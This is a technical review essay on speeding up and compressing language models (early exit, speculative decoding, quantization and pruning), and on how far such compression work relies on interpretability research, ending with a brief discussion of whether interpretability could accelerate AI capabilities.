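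An early exit can raise accuracy because later layers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. On a paraphrase task, ALBERT's error rate increased after layer 10 even though its classifiers grew more confident. In BERT, however, early exit lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 83.6% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, while making the model 1.62 times as fast.

These models give one answer per text, so no later token depends on output from the skipped layers. A model that generates text must choose from a large vocabulary at every exit, and each token it generates affects the ones after it.

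### CALM's exit rules

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, applied early exit to writing. Their method, CALM, uses Google's encoder-decoder model T5 with 8 decoder layers. Only the decoder exits early. They first trained every decoder layer to predict the next token, giving later layers more weight, and then compared three measures of confidence:

- The top-two gap is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely.
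- Saturation is the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after a layer, as in Block Influence but for a single token.
- The learned classifier has one weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant. It predicts whether the top token already matches the one the last layer would choose.

A token exits when its measure reaches a threshold λ. In some settings, the threshold falls as the text gets longer, because an early mistake can affect more of the text than a late one.

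The table shows the results when the average difference from the full model's text was limited to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Layers per token, news summaries | Speed | Layers per token, translation | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two gap | 5.73 | 1.41× | 3.35 | 2.01× |
| Saturation | 8.00 | 1.00× | 7.68 | 1.00× |
| Learned classifier | 7.16 | 1.42× | 5.50 | 2.05× |

The top-two gap used the fewest layers. The classifier appears equally fast because it needs almost no computation, but its speed figures are hard to explain, since running 7.16 of 8 decoder layers should make the model at most 1.12 times as fast. The speeds are estimates from 200 examples, which may account for some of the discrepancy.

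With looser tolerances, the speed-ups slightly exceed the "up to three times" that the paper claims. When summaries were allowed to score up to 0.05 worse against human-written ones, the model using the top-two gap ran an average of 1.73 layers and was 3.53 times as fast.

Schuster and colleagues also tried a perfect rule that exits at the first layer whose top token matches the final one. For summaries, it used an average of only 1.53 layers per token, and the score hardly changed, from 38.32 to 38.24. No real system can use this rule, because it requires knowing the final prediction in advance.

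### What CALM guarantees

CALM also includes a procedure for choosing λ. The user sets a tolerance δ for the average difference between texts written with and without early exit. If human-written references are available, δ can instead limit how much worse the early-exit texts score against them.

The procedure starts with a high threshold and lowers it in small steps. At each step, it measures the average difference Ê on n calibration prompts and computes

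p = exp(−2n(δ − Ê)²)

or p = 1 if Ê is larger than δ. If the true average difference were above δ, the chance of measuring one as small as Ê would be at most p. The procedure stops at the first threshold with p above 0.05 and uses the previous one.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and there are 1,000 prompts. A threshold with a measured difference of 0.06 has a p of about 0.04 and passes. One with a difference of 0.07 has a p of about 0.17 and fails, although 0.07 is within the tolerance. (Schuster and colleagues use a tighter formula that rejects fewer good thresholds.)

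The true average difference then stays within δ for at least 95% of the calibration sets one might draw. This guarantee applies only to the average, so a single summary can be much worse. It also no longer holds if users send different kinds of prompts from those in the calibration set.

### A failed test costs more than two layers

The top-two gap requires a score for every token in the vocabulary, so each test uses the whole output matrix. In Llama-3-8B, the vocabulary has 128,256 entries and each vector has 4,096 numbers:

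output matrix = 128,256 × 4,096 ≈ 525 million weights

Each layer has query and output matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, smaller key and value matrices of 4,096 × 1,024, and three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 (GPT-2 has two):

layer = 2 × 4,096² + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 + 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 ≈ 218 million weights

One test therefore costs about as much as 2.4 layers.

A successful test adds no computation, since the model needs these scores to output a token anyway, but the computation for a failed test is wasted. With exits after layers 8, 16 and 24, a token that leaves at layer 24 has failed two tests, which take as much computation as 4.8 of the 8 layers it skips. With a single exit after layer 16, about 13% of tokens have to leave there to offset the computation used by failed tests. Testing after every layer would add the equivalent of 75 layers for a token that never exits early.

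Each test adds relatively less work in larger models. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports that a test uses the equivalent of 6.5% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, 1.3% of Llama-2-13B and 0.4% of Llama-2-70B. Part of the drop after the first figure comes from the Llama 2 models' vocabulary, which is only a quarter the size of Llama-3.1's. CALM starts the next layer while the test is still running, which saves some time but no computation. On summaries, testing the top-two gap more than doubled the decoder's total arithmetic.

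CALM's other two measures don't need the output matrix. A linear classifier for Llama-3-8B would have 4,097 weights per exit.

### Gaps in the KV cache

Later tokens may still need the keys and values that an exited token never computed in the skipped layers. Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, compare four remedies:

- Recomputing stores the exited token's vector and runs the missing layers later, if another token needs them. This gives back much of the time saved.
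- Copying passes the vector from the exit layer to every skipped layer, which computes keys and values from it. CALM does this.
- Masking hides the exited token from the layers it skipped, so later tokens lose information.
- Ordered exits allow no token to go deeper than the one before it. The cache then has no gaps, but a hard word late in a sentence gets no more layers than an easy one before it.

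Copying the exit layer's vector to the skipped layers takes little computation. In Llama-3-8B, the key and value matrices contain about 4% of a layer's weights, and the software can process all skipped layers at the same time. Copying worked surprisingly well in CALM, where a perfect exit rule lost almost no quality even though most of the vectors were copies. However, each layer had to apply its own key and value matrices to the copied vector. When Schuster and colleagues instead copied the finished keys and values from the exit layer, the summary score fell from about 38 to 23.

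Shen and Zou tested the remedies on Llama 3.2 1B, a small 16-layer model, using math problems from GSM8K. They calculated a speed-up of 3.3 times for a 6% drop in accuracy, assuming a perfect exit rule and no computation for exit tests or missing keys and values. None of the four remedies reached this speed-up. At equal accuracy, masking needed the most layers, and copying was slower than ordered exits. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) likewise recommends measuring speed with realistic exit rules and acknowledges that its analysis leaves out the computation for missing keys and values.

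Shen and Zou's solution keeps a second copy of every layer with its weights in 4 bits. After a token exits, it continues through these faster copies, which fill the cache. This made four models 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast when serving one request at a time. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show where the speed comes from. HQQ and AWQ are two methods for storing weights in 4 bits.

| Version | Tokens per second | GSM8K |
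|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.3 | 78.2 |
| Early exit into 4-bit copies (HQQ) | 45.0 | 74.4 |
| All layers in 4 bits (HQQ) | 47.5 | 69.8 |
| Early exit into 4-bit copies (AWQ) | 46.9 | 77.3 |
| All layers in 4 bits (AWQ) | 48.1 | 76.2 |

In the HQQ version, tokens switched from the original full-precision layers to 4-bit layers after about layer 3 on average, so the method is closer to selective quantization than to skipping layers. Quantization alone was slightly faster, but running the first few layers at full precision recovered 4.6 points of accuracy with HQQ and only 1.1 with AWQ.

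### Drafting with early layers and checking with the rest

Ordinary training does not reward a model for reaching its prediction early. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, followed a programming prompt through a 32-layer Llama model and found that a token needed 23.45 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule would have saved only about 26% of the computation. At one position, the model predicted "range" as early as layer 7, switched to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range".

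The method changes training in two ways. Layer dropout skips random layers, as in LayerDrop, but skips later ones more often. The rate rises from zero at the first layer to 10 or 20% at the last, so the model learns to rely less on late layers. An early-exit loss also trains intermediate layers to predict the next token through the model's own output matrix. Including every layer in this loss at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so each step includes only some of them.

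After continued training on 52 billion tokens, Llama2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 1,900 to 8.1 at layer 16 and stayed at 4.3 at the last layer. But its GSM8K score at full depth fell from 14.3 to 12.2%. Llama3-8B lost more accuracy despite training on 419 billion tokens. Its MMLU score fell from 66.5 to 60.5% and its GSM8K score from 54.2 to 45.0%. Before this training, its perplexity at the middle layer was 110,000, so its early layers needed to improve much more. In a smaller model trained from scratch, middle-layer perplexity rose with the number of training tokens, which could explain why Llama 3's was initially so much higher than Llama 2's.

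Early exit alone was still not good enough for writing. Llama2-7B wrote summaries almost four times as fast when it stopped at layer 8, but their overlap with human summaries fell from 0.079 to 0.012. Elhoushi and colleagues therefore use the early layers only for drafts:

1. Run the first E layers to draft several tokens, one after another.
2. Run the remaining layers on all the drafted tokens at once. This gives the full model's prediction at each position.
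3. Keep the draft up to the first disagreement, and put the full model's token there.
4. Continue drafting from that point.

Suppose a 32-layer model drafts four tokens with its first 8 layers, and the first three are right. Drafting takes 4 × 8 = 32 layer runs. The remaining 24 layers then check all four tokens together and correct the fourth, which takes 24 more runs. The model produces four correct tokens in 56 layer runs instead of 128. This saves time because a GPU generating text for a single user spends most of its time loading weights, and it can load a layer once for all four tokens.

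The check also solves the cache problem. Every token in the final text has passed through all the layers, so no keys or values are missing. The early layers don't need to run again, since their results are already in the cache.

### Why checking preserves the output

If the model always picks its most likely token, drafting doesn't change the final text, apart from tiny rounding differences. The full model keeps a drafted token only if it would have written the same one, and at the first disagreement its own token replaces the draft. Because a decoder's prediction depends only on the tokens before it, each of the full model's predictions up to and including that replacement is based on the same text it would have written without drafting.

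A stricter procedure is necessary when the model samples its tokens. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proves that the following procedure works for any draft. Let q(x) be the draft's probability for token x and p(x) the full model's.

- Keep a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
- After a rejection, draw a new token with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

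Token x then appears through acceptance with probability min(p(x), q(x)) and through replacement with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), which add up to p(x). For example, suppose the draft gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the full model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The procedure rejects half of the drafted "cat" tokens and replaces them with "dog". The final probabilities are 0.3 for "cat" and 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 for "dog", the same as the full model's.

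A bad draft therefore slows generation but does not lower output quality. However, the full model that checks the draft has already been through LayerSkip training, so checking cannot recover the 6 points that Llama3-8B lost on MMLU in that training.

The speed-ups for Llama 2 were:

| Task | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles (CNN/DM) | 1.86× | 1.81× |
| One-sentence summaries (XSum) | 1.54× | 1.34× |
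| Programming (HumanEval) | 1.83× | 1.66× |

The highest speedup, 2.16 times, comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on only 26 billion tokens. An older method drafts by skipping some middle layers of an ordinary model and needs no special training. For Llama2-13B, it reached speedups of 1.56 times on the longer summaries and 1.48 times on the shorter ones, so LayerSkip was faster on one task and slower on the other.

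### How much newer models can skip

Wei and colleagues wanted to estimate how well a model suits early exit before anyone builds a system for it. Their adaptability score combines two numbers for each layer k of a model with L layers. The first is the share of layers skipped by an exit there, w = (L − k)/L. The second, S, is the cosine similarity between the token scores at layer k and those at the last layer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They calculate

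Aₖ = S^α · w^(1−α)

where α sets the balance between them, and average the result over all layers except the last.

Even a very good model can't get close to 1 on this scale, because late exits skip little. If α is ½, a model whose scores were final from the first layer would get about 0.67. If a cosine of 0 becomes an S of 0.5, a model whose intermediate scores were unrelated to the final ones would still get about 0.47. Small differences on this scale can therefore reflect large differences between models.

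Wei and colleagues then tested how many layers these models could skip if the final layer's scores were known in advance. For every token, they ran the full model, compared each layer's scores with the final ones, and exited at the first layer where the similarity reached a threshold. They picked the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than five percentage points.

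| Model | Adaptability score | MMLU accuracy, full → early exit | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 | 41 → 38% | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 54 → 52% | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.47 | 76 → 73% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 24 → 24% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 41 → 39% | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 74 → 69% | 7.26% | 4.48% |

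These savings are tiny. Llama2-7B skipped an average of 1.5 of its 32 layers on MMLU, and a real exit rule would do worse and need extra compute for its tests. The accuracy figures are rough because each test used only 100 questions. Qwen2-7B's result on MMLU means little because the full model scored at the level of guessing.

The evidence shows that models differ widely in how well they suit early exit, but it does not show the steady decline in newer models that Wei and colleagues conclude there is. The score dropped from Llama 2 to Llama 3, but GPT-OSS-20B, from 2025, has the highest score and skips the most. Within the Qwen family, the score rose from 0.36 for Qwen2 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 and 0.51 for Qwen3.

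They also conclude that dense models, which use all their weights for every token, suit early exit better than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks. This conclusion rests mainly on a comparison of two Qwen3 models. GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, is an exception here too.

Their findings about training are more consistent. In Pythia-12B, the middle layers became less similar to the last one as training went on, a trend similar to the rising perplexity in the LayerSkip experiment. Instruction tuning made the scores of a small Qwen3 model settle later. Within a model family, larger models mostly had higher adaptability scores.

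The test with ideal knowledge is also not a true upper limit, because it requires similar scores across the whole vocabulary. If a model always writes its most likely token, only the top token has to match. A rule like CALM's that exits as soon as it does would then leave the text unchanged and might skip far more. This is one reason Shen and Zou's theoretical speed-up is so much larger, though they also used an exit layer trained for the purpose.

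This test also did not include models trained for early exit, but Wei and colleagues did calculate their adaptability scores. LayerSkip training raised Llama3-8B's score from 0.46 to 0.54, which is still lower than GPT-OSS-20B's score without such training.

### Serving many users at once

Most speed-ups so far apply to a single request, which the 2022 survey listed as a main drawback of early exit. A service processes many requests together so that the GPU can load each layer's weights once for all of them. For Llama-2-70B on a recent Nvidia chip, Liu and colleagues measured 25.4 milliseconds per step with 16 requests and 28.1 with 47, so processing almost three times as many tokens took only about 10% longer.

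Skipping layers for only some of the tokens in a batch saves little time, because the GPU still has to load the deep layers if even one token continues. If 90% of tokens exit after a quarter of the layers, a single request should run about 3.1 times as fast. But the chance that all tokens in a batch exit together is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, with 16 requests and only 0.1% with 64.

A system could instead make the whole batch exit or continue together. Liu and colleagues tried this on 64 requests with a LayerSkip version of Llama-2-13B. The model could exit after layer 15 of 40, with a threshold that let about half the tokens exit.

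| Rule | Tokens that exit, GSM8K | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 0% | 26.4 | 46.8 |
| Each request processed alone | 50.7% | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| Exit only if all tokens pass the test | 0.5% | 25.2 | 46.2 |
| Exit if more than half pass | 83.5% | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| Exit if any token passes | 100% | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| DREX | 53% | 20.8 | 44.0 |

Requiring all tokens to pass the exit test almost eliminates early exits. Letting the majority decide ruins the model's output, even though it forces only 17% of tokens on GSM8K and 28% on BBH to exit after failing the test. The errors from these forced exits affect every token that follows.

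DREX decides whether each token exits early based on that token's own test. Tokens that need the deep layers wait at the exit, and every few steps the GPU loads those layers once for all the waiting tokens. In the meantime, their requests either pause or continue from the exit layer's prediction, which the deep layers later check. DREX never checks tokens that passed the test, so unlike LayerSkip's drafts, they can make the output differ from the full model's.

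DREX made Llama-2-70B 2.22 to 2.24 times as fast with artificial exits for 90% of tokens at a quarter of the depth and 40% of the guesses correct. Skipping the deep layers separately for each token, without waiting, increased speed by at most 7%. But no model tested exits this often without a large loss of quality. On real LayerSkip models, DREX wrote news summaries 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast with little change in quality. But early exit lowered these models' scores on GSM8K by up to 33 percentage points, even without batching. The waiting also makes the output less smooth. With Llama-2-70B, the longest pauses within a response were up to 2.64 times as long as without early exit.

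The main competitor to early exit is EAGLE's approach, in which a small added network drafts tokens and the full model checks them all. For Llama-3.1-8B generating text by sampling, EAGLE was 1.25 times as fast as ordinary generation with 16 requests but gave no speed-up with 527, because checking many drafts at once keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. DREX was faster than EAGLE at writing summaries in large batches. For the two larger models, EAGLE was 7 to 36% faster than DREX at continuing passages from books, depending on how strict DREX's exit test was.

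Looped models could make batching easier because they run the same layers several times. Tokens at different depths use the same weights, so the GPU can process them together. Liu and colleagues mention such systems but did not test them.

There is little sign that commercial services use early exit. Liu and colleagues built DREX on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. vLLM already supports EAGLE, but they had to write about 7,000 lines of code to add early exit. They say the main limitation is the quality of today's early-exit models.

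## How much compression research depends on understanding internals

CALM's top-two gap is the difference between two probabilities, so an engineer can use it without knowing what the skipped layers would have done. DuoAttention, however, grew out of the finding that a few heads do most of the retrieval from earlier text. We know of no study that has measured how much compression research relies on such findings about model internals. The closest is *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), which measured the influence of interpretability on natural language processing research as a whole.

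### Citations and survey answers

Mosbach and colleagues started with the papers that ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences on language processing, published from 2018 to 2023. They added everything those papers cite and everything that cites them, which gave a network of 185,384 papers. In spring 2024 they also surveyed 138 people in the field.

Papers on efficient methods cited interpretability and analysis work more often than papers in most other areas did. This work received 11.2% of the references that papers on large language models made to other papers at the two conferences, but only 1.3% of those made by papers on sentiment analysis. The efficiency sample is small, since the conferences filed only 113 papers under that heading.

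A citation doesn't show that a paper depended on the work it cites, and other researchers mostly cite the leading interpretability papers as background. The team therefore took the 50 most cited papers from outside the field and checked which of their citations the database Semantic Scholar labels highly influential. By that label, at least one interpretability or analysis paper strongly influenced 22 of the 50. The 50 are mostly well-known datasets, models and general methods, so this result is little evidence about compression in particular.

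They also examined 456 papers from outside interpretability research that were strongly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. More than a third of these proposed a new method, such as a way to prompt a model with worked examples or to reduce bias. Neither example reduces the resources needed to run a model.

In the survey, 31% of respondents said that interpretability and analysis research is not important for engineering large language models, the highest share among the five areas they rated, although 47% called it somewhat important. Compression was not one of those five areas. The questionnaire's list of research areas describes engineering as distributed training, inference on different hardware and unstable optimization. It puts compression, quantization and distillation under a separate heading, which only 10 of the 138 respondents chose as their own area.

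Most respondents agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not that it would have been impossible. Interpretability researchers rated its effect lower than other respondents did. They may know the field better, or they may be thinking of its average paper while outsiders think of the famous ones.

The study's definition is also very broad, covering every paper that aims at a deeper understanding of the behavior or inner workings of language systems, including their limitations and robustness. A paper showing that a model misreads negated sentences would qualify even if it included no analysis of the model's internals. The starting set leaves out the big machine learning conferences, where many compression papers appear, and the blogs and forums that publish much of the work on circuits.

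### Four degrees of reliance

A more direct approach is to take individual compression methods and ask what each one has to know about the model. The answers fall into roughly four groups:

- Outputs only: the method uses the weights, the loss, or the outputs it is trying to reproduce.
- A statistic: it ranks or adjusts parts by a number calculated from gradients or from activations (the numbers a model computes while processing a text). Block Influence and Michel and colleagues' head score belong here.
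- A finding: it relies on an observation about what happens inside trained models, for instance that a few coordinates are much larger than the rest.
- A functional account: it relies on a claim about what a component does, for instance that a certain head copies details from earlier text.

Distillation is the clearest case of a method that needs only outputs. In the standard form that Girija, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) describe in *Optimizing LLMs for Resource-Constrained Environments*, the student minimizes

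α · (error against the true answer) + (1 − α) · T² · (error against the teacher's probabilities)

α sets the balance between the two errors, and T is a temperature that divides both models' scores in the second error. If the teacher gives three words scores of 2, 1 and 0, its probabilities are 67, 24 and 9%. With a temperature of 2 they become 51, 31 and 19%, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks the less likely words. The factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients at higher temperatures.

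The teacher can even be a model whose weights are secret. In *A Survey on Model Compression for Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe many methods that use ChatGPT or GPT-4 as the teacher and rely only on the text it writes. They add that training a small model on a large model's written reasoning improves the small model's reasoning, although how the ability transfers remains unclear.

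Some forms of distillation train the student to match the teacher's vectors at intermediate layers. This requires access to those vectors, but not an understanding of what they mean.

### SparseGPT and Wanda

SparseGPT and Wanda both set individual weights to zero without retraining. Take one row w of a weight matrix, and let X hold the inputs that this row receives on some calibration text, with one row per input coordinate and one column per token. SparseGPT looks for a row ŵ with many zeros that minimizes

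‖wX − ŵX‖²

so that the matrix still produces nearly the same outputs. When it removes a weight, it also adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Suppose a row computes 1 × (first input) + 0.5 × (second input), and the two inputs are always equal. SparseGPT can remove the second weight and raise the first to 1.5, which leaves the output exactly as it was.

In general, the error that remains after removing weight j and making the best possible adjustment is

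wⱼ² / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, where H = XXᵀ

The matrix H, called the Hessian, records how large the inputs are and how strongly they vary together. Computing all of this exactly would take far too long for a large model, so SparseGPT uses an approximation. In Zhu and colleagues' table, SparseGPT removes half the weights of OPT-175B, an older large model from Meta, and perplexity on Wikipedia text even falls by 0.14.

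Wanda skips the adjustment and gives each weight the score

|wⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the root of the summed squares of the jth input over all tokens. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 50 scores 5, while a weight of 1 on an input of size 2 scores only 2. A method that looked only at the weights would remove the 0.1 first and do more damage.

SparseGPT's ranking reduces to Wanda's if one ignores the connections between inputs. When the inputs don't vary together, H is zero except on its diagonal, where the entries are ‖Xⱼ‖². The error formula then gives wⱼ² · ‖Xⱼ‖², which is the square of Wanda's score.

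We list SparseGPT under outputs only, because its sole aim is to reproduce outputs, and Wanda under statistics, because it ranks weights by the size of their inputs. The distinction between these two groups is slight, since SparseGPT also needs recorded activations for its calculation. The distinction from the other two groups is much clearer, because neither method considers what a weight or a head contributes to the model's abilities. Gupta (2026) points out in *Capability-Guided Compression* that a head that copies words and a head that takes part in multi-step reasoning get the same Wanda score if their weights and activations are equally large.

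### Outliers

Developers of quantization methods had to account for the fact that a few activation coordinates in trained large language models are much larger than all the others. Zhu and colleagues report that performance drops a lot if a method rounds activations without taking this into account.

Suppose a vector is (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 60) and each number has to fit into 8 bits. A simple method divides the range from −60 to 60 into steps of 60/127 ≈ 0.47 and rounds every number to the nearest step. The 60 stays the same, but 0.3 and 0.5 both become 0.47, and −0.2 becomes 0. Without the 60, the largest number would be 0.5, the steps would be about 0.004, and rounding would barely change the other three numbers.

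LLM.int8() deals with this by keeping the few outlier coordinates in higher precision and rounding everything else to 8 bits. On OPT-13B, this left perplexity on web text unchanged to two decimal places.

SmoothQuant instead moves the problem from the activations to the weights. A matrix multiplies each coordinate x by a weight w, and

x · w = (x / s) · (s · w)

for any factor s other than zero. With s = 20, the 60 becomes 3 and the corresponding weights become 20 times as large. The product is the same, but the activations are now much easier to round. The method has to fix s in advance for each coordinate, so it works only because the same coordinates are large for nearly every token. This is an empirical fact about these models that nobody could have derived from the architecture.

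AWQ rounds only the weights. It protects the roughly 1% of weights that matter most to the output, which it identifies by the activations they multiply. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 3-bit weights, the survey's table lists a perplexity increase of 0.42 and a speed-up of 3.2 times.

All three methods depend on knowing how large the values inside the model are. An engineer can divide a coordinate by 20 without knowing what it represents, so these methods reveal little about what the outliers do. Their function can be vital, since removing LLaDA's single dominant coordinate left the model unable to solve math problems.

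### A count of 30 methods

Zhu and colleagues' survey lists 30 different methods in its two results tables, one for quantization and one for pruning. The sorting below is our own, and gives each method the most demanding of the four labels that its description in the survey supports. If a method measures how large numbers are only so it can round them, we don't count that as a statistic, because all rounding requires it.

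| What the method relies on | Quantization | Pruning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | LLM-QAT, BitDistiller, OneBit, LUT-GEMM, GPTQ, QuIP, SpQR, ZeroQuant, KVQuant, WKVQuant | SparseGPT, DSnoT | 12 |
| A statistic | SqueezeLLM | Wanda, SAMSP, LLM-Pruner, Shortened LLaMA, FLAP, SliceGPT, E-Sparse | 8 |
| A finding | LLM.int8(), AWQ, OWQ, SmoothQuant, RPTQ, OliVe, OS+, OmniQuant | – | 8 |
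| A functional account | – | – | 0 |
| No description in the survey | QT, ZeroQuant-FP | – | 2 |

Of the 28 methods the survey describes, 12 need only the model's outputs, 8 use a statistic, and 8 rely on a finding. None relies on an explanation of what a component does.

Several placements are debatable:

- GPTQ, QuIP and DSnoT try to reproduce outputs much as SparseGPT does. Anyone who counts recorded inputs as a statistic should move all four, which leaves 8 methods under outputs only and puts 12 under statistics.
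- AWQ could count as a statistic, since it measures which weights matter. We put it under findings because the survey calls it similar to OWQ, which protects the weights most sensitive to outliers.
- OmniQuant shifts the difficulty from activations to weights, as SmoothQuant does, but it also finds some of its settings by optimization, so it may need the finding less.
- KVQuant and WKVQuant round the KV cache in ways that suit how its numbers are distributed. The survey doesn't say that either method started from an observation about this, but a more generous reader could count both as relying on a finding.

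The share that relies on a finding ranges from 21% to 36%, depending on these choices. The fourth row is zero under all of them.

The eight methods listed under findings all rely on roughly the same finding, that some coordinates of the activations are far larger than others. RPTQ groups coordinates with similar ranges and rounds each group separately, while OS+ reports that the outliers are asymmetric and so shifts each coordinate before scaling it. These observations come from the quantization papers themselves. Researchers who wanted smaller models investigated why rounding had failed, found the cause and worked around it. A paper about such outliers could count as analysis research under Mosbach and colleagues' broad definition, but it would be a stretch to say that compression research depended on interpretability researchers for the insight.

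No pruning method falls in the third or fourth row, though one might expect pruning research to include accounts of what heads and layers do. LLM-Pruner ranks groups of connected weights by their gradients. FLAP measures how much each input varies around its average, on the reasoning that a constant can replace an input that hardly varies. SliceGPT finds the directions in which a layer's vectors vary least and removes them. These methods all use information about the model's internals, but a computer can collect it without anyone looking at the result.

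The tables leave out the distillation methods that the survey covers in its text. Nearly all of these need only outputs, so including them would lower the share that relies on findings. The tables also omit DuoAttention and HeadKV, which would go in the fourth row, now empty. The survey's text dates from mid-2024. *Towards Efficient Language Giants* (2026) covers newer work on quantization, pruning and distillation, along with methods such as parameter sharing, and counting its methods might give a different result. A count also gives an obscure method the same weight as a widely used one.

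### Interpretability borrowed from pruning

Citations between the two fields are hard to interpret partly because ideas have also moved from compression research to the study of internals. Pruning is much older than the study of transformers. According to Girija and colleagues, in 1989 *Optimal Brain Damage* used second derivatives to decide which weights to remove from a network, and in 1993 *Optimal Brain Surgeon* improved the estimate. GPTQ continues this line of work by using the Hessian.

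The best-known papers on attention heads also drew on earlier pruning research. Michel and colleagues' head score matches an older pruning criterion, and Voita and colleagues adapted their gates from an older pruning method. Researchers now remember both papers for what they revealed about heads, but their methods came from work on making networks smaller. PruLong later used the gates for compression. A compression paper that cites Voita and colleagues for their gates is borrowing a pruning technique, and it need not rely on the finding that some heads track grammar.

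Circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a model that carry out one narrow task, often works by pruning as well. Interpretability can also come after compression. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) takes existing models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, quantizes them to 3 or 4 bits or prunes them with SparseGPT and a related method, and then analyzes the weight matrices in all their layers. The analysis is meant to explain what existing compression methods do to a model. It might lead to better methods later, but the methods studied don't depend on it.

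### Compressing with interpretability tools

A few researchers have tried to use interpretability to decide what to compress. One way is to use attribution scores, such as the relevance scores that Voita and colleagues calculated for heads. As a guide to pruning, such a score resembles the statistics in the second row of the table. It estimates how much a part contributed on some sample of text but doesn't identify what the part contributed, and it has to compete with Wanda, which takes very little compute.

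The title *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) expresses the idea that pruning should preserve groups of units that work together.

Gupta's Capability-Guided Compression is the most explicit attempt to bring interpretability tools into pruning. Gupta argues that existing methods distribute cuts across a model without accounting for what each component encodes, and that this helps explain why performance collapses suddenly when compression goes too far. Gupta proposes removing a smaller share of the weights from components that encode more.

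To measure how much a head encodes, Gupta uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few "features" out of a large dictionary. Ideally each feature stands for one recognizable concept, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. Gupta trained one autoencoder for each of the 384 heads of GPT-2 Medium. Each had a dictionary of 512 features, 25 of which could be active at a time. The "capability density" of a head then combines three numbers:

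1. Breadth is the share of the features that are active on at least a certain fraction of the tokens.
2. Diversity is the entropy of how often each feature is active. It is highest when all of them are active equally often.
3. Consistency is the average overlap between the features active on different kinds of text. If 25 features are active on each of two inputs and 10 of them are the same, the overlap is 10 out of 40, or 0.25.

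The density is a geometric mean of the three, so the score is low if any one of them is near zero. The rationale is that removing weights from a head whose activity is spread over many features should destroy more features than removing them from a head that relies on a few.

Gupta then tested three ways of removing half the weights from the heads' output matrices. Uniform pruning removed the same share from every head. Guided pruning removed less from high-density heads, and inverted pruning, meant as a check, removed more from them.

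| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 26.68 |
| Uniform | 27.57 |
| Guided by density | 27.87 |
| Inverted | 27.86 |

The guided version did worse than treating all heads alike, and no better than doing the opposite of what the theory implies. The differences are small and were measured on only about 16,000 tokens, with no estimate of how much they would vary on other text. In a second test, which gives stronger evidence, Gupta removed each of the 384 heads in turn and compared the damage with the head's density. If the theory were right, removing high-density heads would do more damage, but the correlation was −0.066, which is indistinguishable from zero.

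Gupta offers three explanations for these failures. First, the heads of GPT-2 Medium all had similar densities, between 0.63 and 0.80, so density did little to distinguish them. Second, perplexity may not measure the loss of reasoning ability. Third, each autoencoder was trained on only about 65,000 tokens, whereas serious ones are trained on hundreds of millions. All three explanations are plausible, but Gupta's experiment doesn't test them.

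The paper's main positive result is that density has almost no correlation with Wanda's score (−0.054). Gupta concludes that density is a new signal that existing measures miss. Density does differ from Wanda's score, but a list of random numbers would also have no correlation with it. A new signal is useful only if it predicts something that matters, such as damage from removal, and so far density doesn't. The experiment also never tested Wanda as a competing way to prune, because all three versions removed the smallest weights within each head.

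Capability-Guided Compression counts features, measures how evenly and consistently they occur, and turns the result into a number, without anyone examining what the features represent. We would therefore group it with Wanda under statistics, even though its statistic comes from an interpretability tool. HeadKV is closer to a functional account because it scores heads on retrieval and reasoning.

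A larger model and better autoencoders might give a different result, but the comparison would have to be stricter. A method that uses circuits or autoencoders would have to beat random head removal, deepest-first layer removal, and Wanda at the same model size and after the same recovery training. It would also have to be tested on written answers, since Gupta argues that perplexity does not show the loss of reasoning.

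## Whether this work supports the worry that interpretability speeds up AI

So far, simple measurements have helped engineers prune models more than interpretability tools have. This should only slightly reassure people who fear that interpretability speeds up AI, because their fear is mostly about what the field may discover later, and compression is a small part of that fear.

### The worry in its holders' terms

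*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) is a forum post by a supporter of interpretability research. The writer guesses that the field is not yet close to insights that would make models much more capable, but thinks it would probably stumble on serious capability improvements before it understood models well enough to make them safe. Researchers would then have to work in private, ideally within a network of people who have promised not to use the findings to build stronger models. The writer accepts that secrecy slows research, and considers it much more important to keep direct capabilities work private than interpretability work.

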